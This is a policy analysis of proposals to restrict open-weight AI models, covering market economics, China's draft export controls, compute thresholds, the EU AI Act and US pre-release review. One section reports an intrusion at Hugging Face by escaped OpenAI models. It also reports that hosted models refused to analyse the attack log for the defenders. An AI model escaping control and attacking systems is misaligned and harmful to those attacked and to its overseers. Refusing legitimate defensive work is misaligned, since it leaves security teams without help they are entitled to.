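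Most of the signatories have money at stake. Forlini (2026) points out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, while some of its largest customers are designing their own chips. Replit buys models for the coding platform it sells and wants them to be cheap. OpenAI sells closed models, but it may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer. In June, the administration had effectively forced two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market.

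Companies that sell closed models would gain from a ban on open ones. David Sacks, a White House adviser, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The Decoder reports that Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, thought the dispute was mostly about money and market power. Financial interest doesn't make either side's arguments wrong, but claims about the losses a ban would cause need better support than the word of companies that stand to gain or lose from it.

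### What open models save

The economic figure that defenders of open models cite most is an estimated $24.8 billion a year in savings from switching to them. It comes from *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025), which studied sales on OpenRouter. Closed models took 96% of the revenue there, although open models were 87% cheaper on average. For each closed model used between June and August 2025, Nagle and Yue looked for an open model that was cheaper and scored higher on a benchmark. They multiplied the price difference by the amount of use and added up the results. Switching would have cut total spending by about 70.6%, or $24.8 billion in a worldwide market of $35.1 billion.

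But customers could have made these savings and didn't. The American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* reasonably cites the figure as a potential benefit of open models. Because nobody is making these savings now, a ban would only remove the chance to make them later.

Nagle and Yue also ran the calculation the other way, which is closer to what a ban would do. They estimated that if users of open models had to move to the cheapest closed model of at least equal quality, total spending would rise by only 1.0% to 3.5%, or $350 million to $1.23 billion a year. The increase is small because open models had a small share of the market and some closed models are cheap.

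The true cost of losing all open models is probably higher, because use has grown since the summer of 2025. By April 2026, Chinese developers' models handled more than 45% of weekly use on OpenRouter, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. The data also leave out models that people run on their own machines or have fine-tuned, and open weights are most useful in those cases.

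The calculation also assumes that closed models would cost the same without open competitors. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of AI prices, found that closed developers cut their prices after each major open release. If closed models cost 5% more without that pressure and customers kept buying as much as before, they would pay about $1.7 billion more a year (5% of 96% of $35.1 billion), which is above Nagle and Yue's highest estimate. Customers might well keep buying. In *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, models priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, though this compares different models and doesn't show how customers would respond to a general price rise. Nobody seems to know whether prices would rise by 1% or 20%, and the difference matters more than anything Nagle and Yue could measure directly.

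The estimates also have weaknesses. OpenRouter handles less than 1% of the market, and its customers may be unusually willing to switch models. Nagle also works at the Linux Foundation, which signed the industry letter. Most importantly, the calculation removes every open model, whereas a ban on Chinese models would leave those from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral available.

Prices in 2026 suggest that some customers could replace a banned model cheaply. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares the cost of running the same large set of tests on different models. Kimi K3 cost $2,437, 29% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 57% less than Anthropic's Fable 5. GLM-5.2 cost $712, and the American model Grok 4.5 cost $640. A business that lost access to GLM-5.2 could therefore switch to Grok 4.5 and pay slightly less, if it did the job. A business that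 needed Kimi K3's ability would have to pay considerably more for a replacement.

The burden on startups is harder to estimate. The founders' letter cites a survey in which nearly half of respondents used open-weight models in their products, as JP Schnapper-Casteras reports for the Atlantic Council. The respondents came from the signatories' own network, and the figure covers open models from every country. The investment firm a16z, which signed the industry letter, says that 80% of developers who build with open tools use Chinese ones. People sometimes misquote this as a share of all startups.

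Suhail Doshi, a founder and a member of the startup association, predicted that a ban would instantly put hundreds of companies out of business. That seems too strong for companies that rent an unmodified model from a host, since they could rent a different one. A company that has fine-tuned a Chinese model on its own data would be worse off, because it would have to repeat the training on another model and check that its product still worked. Large companies would have more work to move, but they also have more time and staff to do it. According to the American Action Forum, AT&T already uses open models, some of them Chinese, for about a quarter of its AI work and expects that share to reach 80%.

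### Research, privacy and local control

Some safety research is impossible without weights. A researcher who has them can examine a model's internal calculations, retrain it to see how its safeguards fail, and repeat an experiment years later on the same version. A customer of a hosted model can do little of this, and the provider may change or withdraw the model during a study. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said that losing access to all Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

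Researchers could do much of this work on American open models. They can study gpt-oss, for example, to learn why trained refusals are so easy to remove. But testing whether Kimi K3 contains a backdoor requires Kimi K3's weights. The Manhattan Institute reports that CAISI found DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives even when testers used downloaded weights. Without the weights, CAISI could not have told whether the model or DeepSeek's hosted service was responsible. A ban that also covered researchers would make it harder to discover flaws that might justify the ban.

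This is a strong argument for exempting research, but a weaker one for leaving commercial use unrestricted. It also has a technical limit. James Landay of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) says in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) that weights alone don't let anyone study how the training data shaped a model. Developers would have to publish the data to make that possible, and few do.

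Open weights help protect privacy, because a hospital can run a model on its own servers instead of sending patient records to an AI company. Local models also keep working when the internet connection fails, and they respond faster. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone, for which a delay of a few tens of milliseconds is too long. Nobody can switch off a local copy remotely. Landay thinks the June order against Anthropic's models showed how quickly customers could lose access to a closed model in a trade dispute.

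Many uses of open-weight models would survive a narrow restriction. A drone needs a small, fast model, which a threshold rule aimed at the most capable models would not cover. Few organisations own enough hardware to run a model as large as Kimi K3, and those that run it through a host must trust the host with their data, much as they would trust a closed developer. The users with the most to lose fall between these two groups, such as a bank or a government contractor that can afford a server or two and has data it can't send out. They could still use an American open model, but it might be less capable.

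### Concentration at home and influence abroad

If only a few companies controlled the best models, they would decide who could use them, at what price, and which values to build into them. Open models seem to work against this, though the evidence is indirect. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that a standard index of concentration in the market for running language models fell from 4,558 to 2,086. The index is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The fall is equivalent to going from about two companies of equal size to nearly five. Competition among closed developers may account for much of the fall.

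Open weights may also move market power instead of dispersing it. In the days around Kimi K3's launch, Zhipu's shares fell by 35% and those of MiniMax, another Chinese developer of open models, by 17%. Futures tied to Anthropic and OpenAI, which were not yet listed, lost 1.8% and 5.0%. Other news also moved the markets at the time, so Taboga doesn't attribute the falls to the launch alone. But the pattern fits the idea that a free model mainly hurts companies that have little else to sell, while profits shift to those with cloud services and established customers. Several of the companies best placed to benefit, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, signed the letter. Landay worries that if "open" means only "downloadable", one small group of powerful companies will replace another.

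The argument about influence abroad is that other countries will keep using Chinese models whatever the United States does. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones, according to the Manhattan Institute. Developers had built more than 151,000 derivatives of Qwen. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up an AI organisation based in Shanghai. Fortune (2026) observed that Xi Jinping was now making the same case for openness as Nvidia's chief executive. Brookings compares a ban to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which kept the cars out of the United States but did not stop them from dominating markets elsewhere.

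A ban on all open releases would remove American developers from a market in which they have more than a third of downloads, and would leave foreign users with little choice but to use Chinese models. A ban on American use of Chinese models would leave American developers free to compete abroad and might give them more customers at home. Its effect on foreign opinion is harder to predict. It could also harm some American releases, since the Manhattan Institute says that several of this year's largest were built on Chinese models. The institute proposes getting more American models published. Developers would release open versions on a schedule, after independent risk tests, and in return could cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law.

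### Whom a ban on business use would stop

In Anthropic's statement of July 27, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts much of the industry's case. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agrees that they strengthen competition. He objects to banning American businesses from using open models mainly because a ban would do little about his greatest fear, that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for military superiority or repression. Such a government could keep its best model secret, so it hardly matters whether American businesses can use the ones it lets companies publish.

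Amodei also fears that criminals or terrorists will use a capable model for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and thinks open models may make this more likely. But a ban that applies only to legitimate businesses would not deter them. Amodei concedes that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but denies that this was ever Anthropic's aim.

This objection is close to decisive against a ban meant to prevent misuse. A ban on hosts would hinder misuse a little more, because an attacker without enough chips to run the model would have to find a foreign host or rent hardware and set up the model. The objection is much weaker if the government is worried about a hidden flaw. A company that installs a model with a backdoor is the victim, so a rule for businesses would cover the people it was meant to protect.

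Besides mandatory safety tests, Amodei wants tighter controls on chips and action against industrial-scale distillation. Both would hold back future Chinese models but would not affect those already published. Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to agree to it. China might agree to testing for biological weapons risks, since those weapons threaten it too.

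The statement fits poorly with the New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI had lobbied for restrictions on Chinese models. Sources in Palazzolo and Efrati's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* said more specifically that the two companies wanted government reviews to cover competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI, and were warning about Chinese open models.

Lobbying for wider reviews is consistent with the statement's call for mandatory testing and with Amodei's denial that Anthropic ever sought a ban. Anthropic declined to comment to the Times. OpenAI told the paper that both open and closed models had a role and that the country needed a national framework. The reports rest largely on unnamed officials and industry sources, so it is hard to know how far either company went.

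### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The industry letter and Anthropic's statement disagree most directly about who gains from wide access. The signatories say open models strengthen defence. Amodei thinks it "at least as likely" that attackers will gain more, and doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop.

Defenders don't need to gain much for an open release to do no net harm. In the earlier example, a release would raise the number of serious attacks in a year from 100 to 102. If it also helped defenders block 2% of all serious attacks, including those by criminals who don't use the model, the total would return to about 100. This is plausible for cyberattacks, because one person can find a flaw and one company can fix it for millions of users. However, the fix has to reach those users in time, as the Firefox experiment showed.

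Biology looks much worse for defenders. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did under Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. An open model might help design a vaccine, but it can't make or deliver the doses. A single successful attack could also kill so many people that counting attacks would make little sense. The signatories' argument is therefore reasonable for software but weak for biology, where they offer no example.

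Amodei wants pre-release testing to settle the question. Testing can show what a model would let an attacker do, but it provides little evidence of how fast hospitals and software companies would respond. The balance also depends on what else defenders could use. If a closed developer gives trusted security teams a less restricted version of its model, an open model helps them less than the signatories assume.

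### A refusal at Hugging Face

The intrusion at Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI models is the best-known case where that alternative was missing. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the security team had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, full of real attack commands that hosted models would not process. The team later said the models that refused were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

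Hugging Face says that using GLM-5.2 let it finish in hours a job that would usually take days, and that none of the stolen credentials in the log left its systems. According to Brookings, the copy it used was a compressed version made by Nvidia. A ban on Zhipu's models that covered derivatives would have prohibited Hugging Face from using Nvidia's version to investigate the attack, even though both companies and the attacking model are American.

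That is a good illustration of the harm a badly drafted ban could do, but one case is little evidence of how often it would happen. Hugging Face detected the intrusion without GLM-5.2, which helped with the investigation after the attack. Nobody tried the same job with an American open model, so the case doesn't show that a Chinese one was necessary. Hugging Face also has a direct interest in open models because its business is based on them, and it later signed the industry letter. In its own report, it cautioned that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

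The obvious remedy is for closed developers to recognise defenders. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme after the attack, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. But such programmes have gaps, and the security company PromptArmor notes that Anthropic's covered Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable 5. SANS, an institute that trains security staff, advises teams to test a capable open model before they need one, because applying for an exception during an attack is not a workable fallback. This suggests that any government restricting such open models should exempt security work in advance, on terms that teams can rely on without asking permission first.

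### Regulating conduct instead of code

Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, proposes that regulators and prosecutors "focus on conduct, not code". The government could prosecute the theft of trade secrets and the use of fraudulent accounts to copy a model's answers. It could also restrict access to chips and refuse to buy products it distrusts. None of these measures would stop a private company from running weights that anyone can download. Schnapper-Casteras is general counsel of a venture capital firm that invests in AI, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest.

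Restricting uses is appealing partly because conduct is easier to define than a forbidden model. Schnapper-Casteras asks what a ban on Chinese models would mean for a model that an American startup had improved, or for a derivative on a server in Europe. A law against breaking into computers applies whether the intruder used Kimi K3, a closed model or no AI at all, and it does not restrict Airbnb's use of AI in customer service. US officials have been tempted to ban new technologies before. In the 1990s they treated strong encryption as a threat, and it later became a routine part of online security.

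Laws that punish conduct mostly work after the harm is done. They deter people who expect to be caught and have something to lose, but they are least useful against a foreign government or someone willing to die in the attack, and they can't repair a catastrophe. Governments restrict explosives as well as outlawing murder, because by the time someone has broken the murder law it is too late. Whether an open model is more like explosives or encryption depends on what it can do. Laws on conduct seem the better starting point for fraud and ordinary hacking, but they are plainly not enough for a model that could help an amateur cause a pandemic. Even then, a restriction would have to come before the weights were public to do much good.

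The table describes restrictions that have no exemptions and take effect when people already hold copies of earlier models. "Slow" means a determined person could still find another model or source.

| Restriction | Whom it would stop or slow | Lawful users it would burden |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all open releases | Attackers who would have used the next domestic open model, until a foreign one matched it | Domestic open developers, researchers, startups, and anyone who needs to run new models privately |
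| Threshold rule | Attackers who need more ability than existing open models offer, if the rule reaches the developer in time | Developers of the strongest open models, and the security teams and businesses that need them; users of small models would notice little |
| Country-of-origin ban | Businesses that might install a flawed model; attackers who depend on domestic hosts, slightly | Startups and larger companies that use or have fine-tuned that country's models, and researchers who test them |
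| Developer ban | The same groups, for one company's models only | Customers of that developer, including those who use its weaker and harmless models |
| Model ban | Casual misusers who rely on well-known download sites, until they switch to a similar model | Businesses built on the model and, if the ban covers derivatives, on its modified versions |
| Use ban | Offenders whom the police can identify and reach, and people whom the threat of punishment deters | Few, unless a vague definition also catches security testing or research |

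## Writing a rule for a whole category of models

The drafters of a general rule must describe the models it covers before most of them exist. They can ban the whole category, restrict only models above a measured threshold, or make release depend on a test. Governments have written rules of all three kinds, and most of these rules are more lenient toward open weights than one might expect from the arguments for restricting them.

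### Banning a category outright

An outright ban is the shortest rule to write and covers the most models. Özcan and colleagues report more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025, and even among the ten most downloaded, some were about 400 times as large as others. A ban on publishing weights would treat them all alike. If the drafter exempts small or weak models to avoid this, the ban becomes a threshold rule.

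The word "publish" also needs a definition. If letting approved users download a model doesn't count as publishing it, a developer can avoid the ban by approving everyone who applies. If it does count, the ban also stops a company from licensing its model to a hospital that wants to run it privately. Drafters would have to specify what checks on recipients separate a private licence from a public release.

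The closest real examples are bans on narrower categories. On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of technologies that may not be exported or may be exported only with a licence. Of the 40, 23 are in AI, according to MOFCOM's announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026). Six of the 23 would be banned from export outright, according to an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

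One of the six covers AI that generates malicious code and rewrites it to escape detection. It applies only to systems that meet specified technical levels and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Another covers large models that a company trains on China's "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law, and then offers as a service.

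These two prohibitions need different proof. A tester can check whether a system writes malicious code, but nobody can reliably tell from the weights alone what data a developer used. A ban based on training data therefore depends on the developer's records. Chinese officials can demand those records from a Chinese company, while an American official who copied the clause would have no practical way to apply it to Moonshot.

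American drafters took the opposite approach in January 2025, when the Biden administration's export rule for AI put controls on the weights of certain closed models, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. Leaving open models out makes some sense, because a government can help a company keep its weights secret but can't make published weights secret again. However, a developer can escape such a rule by releasing its weights, which gives it an incentive to publish. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, so nobody found out whether developers would have done that.

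### The three measurements in China's draft

Most of the AI entries in the Chinese draft are restrictions, which means a company needs a licence to export the technology. The entry that matters most for open weights covers the core technology of large models, including the weights, the underlying source code, the architecture, and methods for training a model or running it efficiently. A model falls under the entry if its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, if it has at least two trillion parameters (another word for weights), or if it is among the world's top ten. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) and Jincheng Tongda & Neal both read the entry as requiring only one of these conditions.

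The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) instead describes the size test as applying only to models trained on "important data", a less sensitive class than core data. If so, a developer that used no such data and stayed out of the top ten could freely export a model of any size. But the stricter reading is probably right, because Akin lists models trained on important data separately from large models, which agrees with ChinaTalk and the Chinese lawyers.

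The draft needs more than one measurement because computing and size can come apart. A common approximation for the computing that goes into training is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, training takes about six operations per active parameter, two to make the prediction and four to adjust the weights. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for that token, and in many large models, called mixtures of experts, they are only a small part of the total. Training a model with 30 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fourteenth of China's threshold of 10²⁶. The result would be the same whether the model had one trillion parameters in total or ten trillion. To reach the threshold with that design, the developer would need about 556 trillion tokens.

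The table applies this to four invented models, each trained on 40 trillion tokens. It also includes the European Union AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

| Active parameters | Total parameters | Training compute | Over 10²⁵ (EU) | Over 10²⁶ (China) | Two trillion or more (China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 1.9 trillion | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | No | No | No |
| 30 billion | 2.5 trillion | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | No | No | Yes |
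| 95 billion | 2.4 trillion | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | Yes |
| 450 billion | 450 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | No |

The third model uses the total and active parameter counts in the name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, but its number of tokens is an assumption. The resulting compute figure is close to Epoch AI's estimate, cited by ChinaTalk, of roughly 2 × 10²⁵ for the Chinese models with the most training compute. No Chinese model released by October 20 had reached 10²⁶, so the compute test would have covered none of them. The size test would have covered four: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8. The first two rows show how easily a developer might avoid the size test. ChinaTalk points out that developers choose the number of parameters, so laboratories could aim just below two trillion.

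The top-ten test is the vaguest and may be the widest. According to ChinaTalk, a model can qualify by its overall performance, a specialised ability, how much people use it, its safety or the efficiency of its training, and the draft names no ranking body. One top-ten list for each quality could cover 50 different models, and a second ranking body that disagreed with the first would add more. A weak model could need a licence because it was popular, and another model could need one because it was among the ten safest.

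Akin adds that a model's rank is determined at the time of export. A developer can know a model's size before training starts and can budget its compute, but can't know its rank until other companies have released their models. Ranking is therefore by far the worst of the three tests for anyone who wants to obey the rule.

### Why publishing would be easier than selling

Despite these thresholds, the draft would hardly restrict open releases. Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers falls outside it. Future open releases could get automatic licences, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). The ministry's spokesperson told the state news agency Xinhua that companies would get clearance essentially as soon as they filed (谢 and 黄, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, 2026). Foreign customers could also keep using a restricted model through an app, a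 website or a programming interface, since the weights would stay in China.

However, Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that handing the weights to one foreign customer counts as an export, even if the Chinese company keeps all its intellectual property. A developer could therefore get permission to release a model to the whole world more easily than permission to license it to a single bank in Singapore.

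That makes little sense as protection against misuse, because any criminal can get a publicly released model, whereas a single customer is easy to vet. It makes more sense as industrial policy. ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models are mainly there to protect intellectual property, and Chinese developers have won users abroad by publishing their models. A government worried about dangerous capability could borrow China's measurements but would have to reverse the exemptions.

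Even an automatic licence requires the developer to announce a release in advance, and officials could presumably stop granting licences automatically if they disliked what they saw. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, finds it unclear what immediate clearance would mean in practice. In July, Reuters had reported ministry meetings about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones. Graham Webster, a China scholar at Stanford, argued in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that Beijing already had the power to limit open releases, and that its not having done so suggested officials were not very worried. The October draft fits that reading fairly well.

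The consultation closed on November 15, and no final list had appeared by early December. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), a note the Korean law firm posted on December 1, said the final scope was still to come. Two days later, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) also called the list a proposal.

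One part has been in force since October 16. Companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, and must also register exports already under way. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and completed open releases within a week, according to a state-media account cited in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. DeepSeek has no model above two trillion parameters, so it presumably registered because of its ranking or to be safe. In November, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is well above the size threshold. So far, the registration rule doesn't seem to have held back open releases. On the form, companies mainly state who is sending what to whom, for what use and at what price, and MOFCOM's list of the main items includes no safety test.

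### How a threshold ages

A fixed parameter threshold covers more models as ordinary models grow. ChinaTalk expects the next releases from DeepSeek, Zhipu and others to exceed two trillion parameters, and The Straits Times reports that Alibaba plans models of five to ten trillion. A threshold that covered four Chinese models in October 2026 could cover most of the leading ones a year later, whether or not they were more dangerous than the models it was written for.

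Dangerous models can also come to need less compute than the threshold. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years, and a rule set at 10²⁶ would no longer cover it. Distillation makes this worse, because it can give a small model much of a large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. If the legislature keeps lowering the threshold in response, the rule will cover more and more harmless models.

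In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because a rule based on size and cost could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. Later evidence supports his objection. Kimi K3 was the strongest open model in the British and American cyberattack tests of July 2026, but Epoch AI's estimates put its training compute below the bill's threshold. According to ChinaTalk, SB 53, the transparency law that California passed a year later, uses the same compute threshold.

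SB 1047 also had to specify how to count the compute of fine-tuned models. Counting only the fine-tuning would classify a modified Kimi K3 as a small model, while including the original training would make a student who fine-tuned it over a weekend a frontier developer. The bill treated a fine-tuned version as a new covered model only if the extra training used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. This exempted the student, but it also left the original developer as the only party responsible for a version that someone else had cheaply made more dangerous.

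A drafter should also say which computing counts toward the total. In reinforcement learning, a model produces large numbers of practice answers and learns from those that score well. Producing the answers takes computing that the simple formula leaves out. Two honest companies could report quite different totals for the same model unless the rule specifies whether to include it.

Ranking avoids these problems, but a top-ten list always has ten models on it, however many are dangerous. If fifty models could help someone make a virus, a single list would leave out forty, and if none could, it would still include ten. A test of what a model can do should age better than any numerical cutoff, because "can take over this kind of network without help" means the same thing next year. But that ability may matter less as defences improve, and developers may learn to train models for the test.

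China's commerce ministry promises to remove technologies from its export-control list once they are no longer advanced, according to ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). That suits a list meant to protect a technological lead. A safety rule can't drop a model just because a newer one has overtaken it, since the older model is just as capable of harm as before. Regulators would have to judge whether defenders had caught up. Either way, an agency needs the power to change the threshold, because passing a new law each time would take too long.

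### Using a number to decide who must test

Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". This gives its developer extra duties but doesn't stop the model's release.

Below the threshold, a developer that publishes a model's weights and architecture under a free licence doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act requires for other general-purpose models, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. Kimi K3's licence may not qualify as free, because it requires large sellers to sign a separate agreement.

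Models above the line lose the exemption. The developer has to notify the European Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Protection against theft makes little sense for weights that anyone can download. The Commission can also designate a model below the line for other reasons, such as its number of parameters, so the second model in the table might still be covered.

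Under the Act, developers test their own models and need no official approval before release. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Özcan and colleagues note that, because open models are hard to monitor after release, the code encourages their developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the businesses that build on them. The French company Mistral was reportedly among those that committed to the code.

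This two-step design seems better than banning every model above the threshold. Compute and size are poor measures of danger, but they are easy to check and good enough for deciding which models to test. A harmless model above the threshold then has to be tested but can still be released. The design still fails if a dangerous model falls below the threshold, which is a good reason to set it low and to let an agency select other models for testing.

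SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, would have required developers to write a safety plan and to be able to shut a covered model down completely. Developers of open models objected that nobody can shut down a copy on someone else's computer, and legislators narrowed the duty to copies under the developer's control. The bill could then apply to open models without forbidding them, but the shutdown duty would have had very little effect on those models.

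### The American review before release

President Trump set up a voluntary US review of models with Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how it works. National security agencies build classified tests of how capable models are at cyberattacks. A model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks its developer for access for up to 30 days before the first release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

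Keeping the test secret prevents attackers from learning what to aim for and developers from training for it. But a company can't plan an open release around a threshold it isn't allowed to see, and someone who fine-tunes an open model is even less likely to know that the new version has crossed it. The tests described also cover only cyberattacks, so an open model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at virology could pass without anyone checking its virology capabilities.

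According to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, the government had still not published the framework under the order by October 13, so it was unclear which models the framework covered. Conner calls it a de facto licensing system, which is a reasonable description even though participation is voluntary. Shivam recounts that the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's Fable 5 only ten days after the order, and a company that watched this happen may not feel free to refuse a request for 30 days' access.

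For open weights, the biggest gap in the testing is the exemption for Chinese open-weight models that White House officials described in August. An American developer of open models may therefore wait up to a month for a review that its main competitors skip. Open models are about four months behind closed ones, so a month is a large part of any lead one of them could have. The exemption also leaves out the models that prompted the dispute. An invitation to a voluntary test would have meant little to a company in Beijing, as defenders of the exemption could point out, but the government can test a foreign model without the developer's agreement once the model is available.

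### The three zones of Concordia AI and Zhipu

The most detailed method written specifically for open releases is a framework that Concordia AI produced with Zhipu (Z.AI), a company that makes such releases. In it, Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A green model may be released in full, with documentation and some effort to monitor what happens afterwards, but only if the risk would be acceptable even from a maliciously modified version. A yellow model gets a restricted or staged release, for instance to vetted researchers, or through the developer's own service while the evaluation continues. For a red model, the developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again.

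The developer assigns a model to a color category by considering where people will run it, who might misuse it, what it can do after hostile fine-tuning, and how well society could withstand the harm. The first three raise the risk, and the last determines how much risk is tolerable. A model that is red today could therefore be yellow in two years if software companies get much faster at releasing fixes.

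Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. An open model lacks a closed model's filters and account checks, and releasing it makes it available to every kind of user at once, from amateurs with ready-made tools to teams with resources like the developer's. The argument is sound, and it is a reason not to set the same capability threshold for open and closed models in any law. Most of the legal texts above treat open models more leniently than closed ones.

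The framework would be hard to enact as it stands. It relies on holistic judgment, with no formula for combining the four considerations, so two careful reviewers could put the same model in different zones. A company making its own decision can tolerate that, but a developer facing a fine would want to know in advance where the yellow zone ended. The framework also bases the amount of review on how a model compares with the closed frontier, with outside audits for models that surpass it and much lighter checks for those well below. This has the same weakness as Moonshot's standard for cyber capability, because a developer that always stays a little behind never faces the most thorough review.

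Zhipu followed the yellow route with GLM-5.3, releasing it first to security partners, then to hosted customers and finally to everyone. It published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Zhipu helped write the document that describes this process, so the document is better evidence of the order of events than of how demanding the evaluations were. In the later Firefox experiment, researchers built working attacks with GLM-5.3. Either the testing missed this important ability, or the partners noticed it and Zhipu published the weights anyway.

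A legislature could still require developers to offer hosted access to a model for a few weeks before releasing its weights. This would cost developers little, since they can charge for access, and the host can fix a fault or withdraw the model during that time. But the law would have to state which test results block the release of the weights, or it would only delay the release.

### Who does the testing

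Developers know their models best and can test them before anyone else has a copy, but they also want to publish them. Özcan and colleagues observe that Meta released its most advanced open models without any public assessment against its own safety framework, and that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. If developers do the testing, outsiders must at least be able to repeat it.

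The government tester CAISI has shown that it can work fast. CAISI and its British counterpart published their evaluation of Kimi K3 a week after the launch, before the weights came out. A legal test would have to do more than that evaluation, which covered only cyberattacks and involved no hostile fine-tuning.

The testing workload looks manageable for some risks. If 20 models a year crossed the threshold and each took a team four weeks to test, two teams could handle the 80 weeks of work. Biological risks are harder to test because a trial with hundreds of human volunteers takes longer than four weeks. A regulator would have to use faster substitutes and accept less certain results, or hold models back for much longer than 30 days.

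CAISI's independence can be questioned because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also decides whom to put on the Entity List and had considered listing several Chinese developers. This gives the department a motive to find rival models dangerous. The Kimi K3 evaluation shows no sign of such bias, since its results weakened the case for a ban. Working with the British institute also helped guard against bias, because a second government had to agree with the findings.

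The June order concentrates power more than that. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error. It recommends bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and face limits on outside work that keep them from depending on AI companies for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. An outside check would lengthen each review, but it seems worth a week or two when the threshold is secret.

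Lawmakers also have to decide what happens if the tester misses its deadline. If the model can be released anyway, an understaffed agency will approve dangerous releases by default. If the developer has to keep waiting, officials can ban a model just by being slow. The staged sequence could avoid this by letting the developer sell hosted access after the deadline but making it wait for a decision before publishing the weights. Hosted access could be withdrawn if the model turned out to be dangerous.

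### When a foreign developer refuses

No American or European law can make a company in Beijing submit a model for testing before publication. The EU can fine a developer that does business in Europe, but this is a weak threat to one that only posts files on the internet. A drafter who requires testing before release therefore also needs a rule for models released without it.

The simplest option is to treat refusal as failure and forbid domestic hosts and businesses from using the model. This is fair on paper because it applies to every country, but in practice it could work much like a ban on Chinese models and harm startups and researchers in the same way. It would also keep a harmless model off the market if its developer hadn't submitted the required paperwork.

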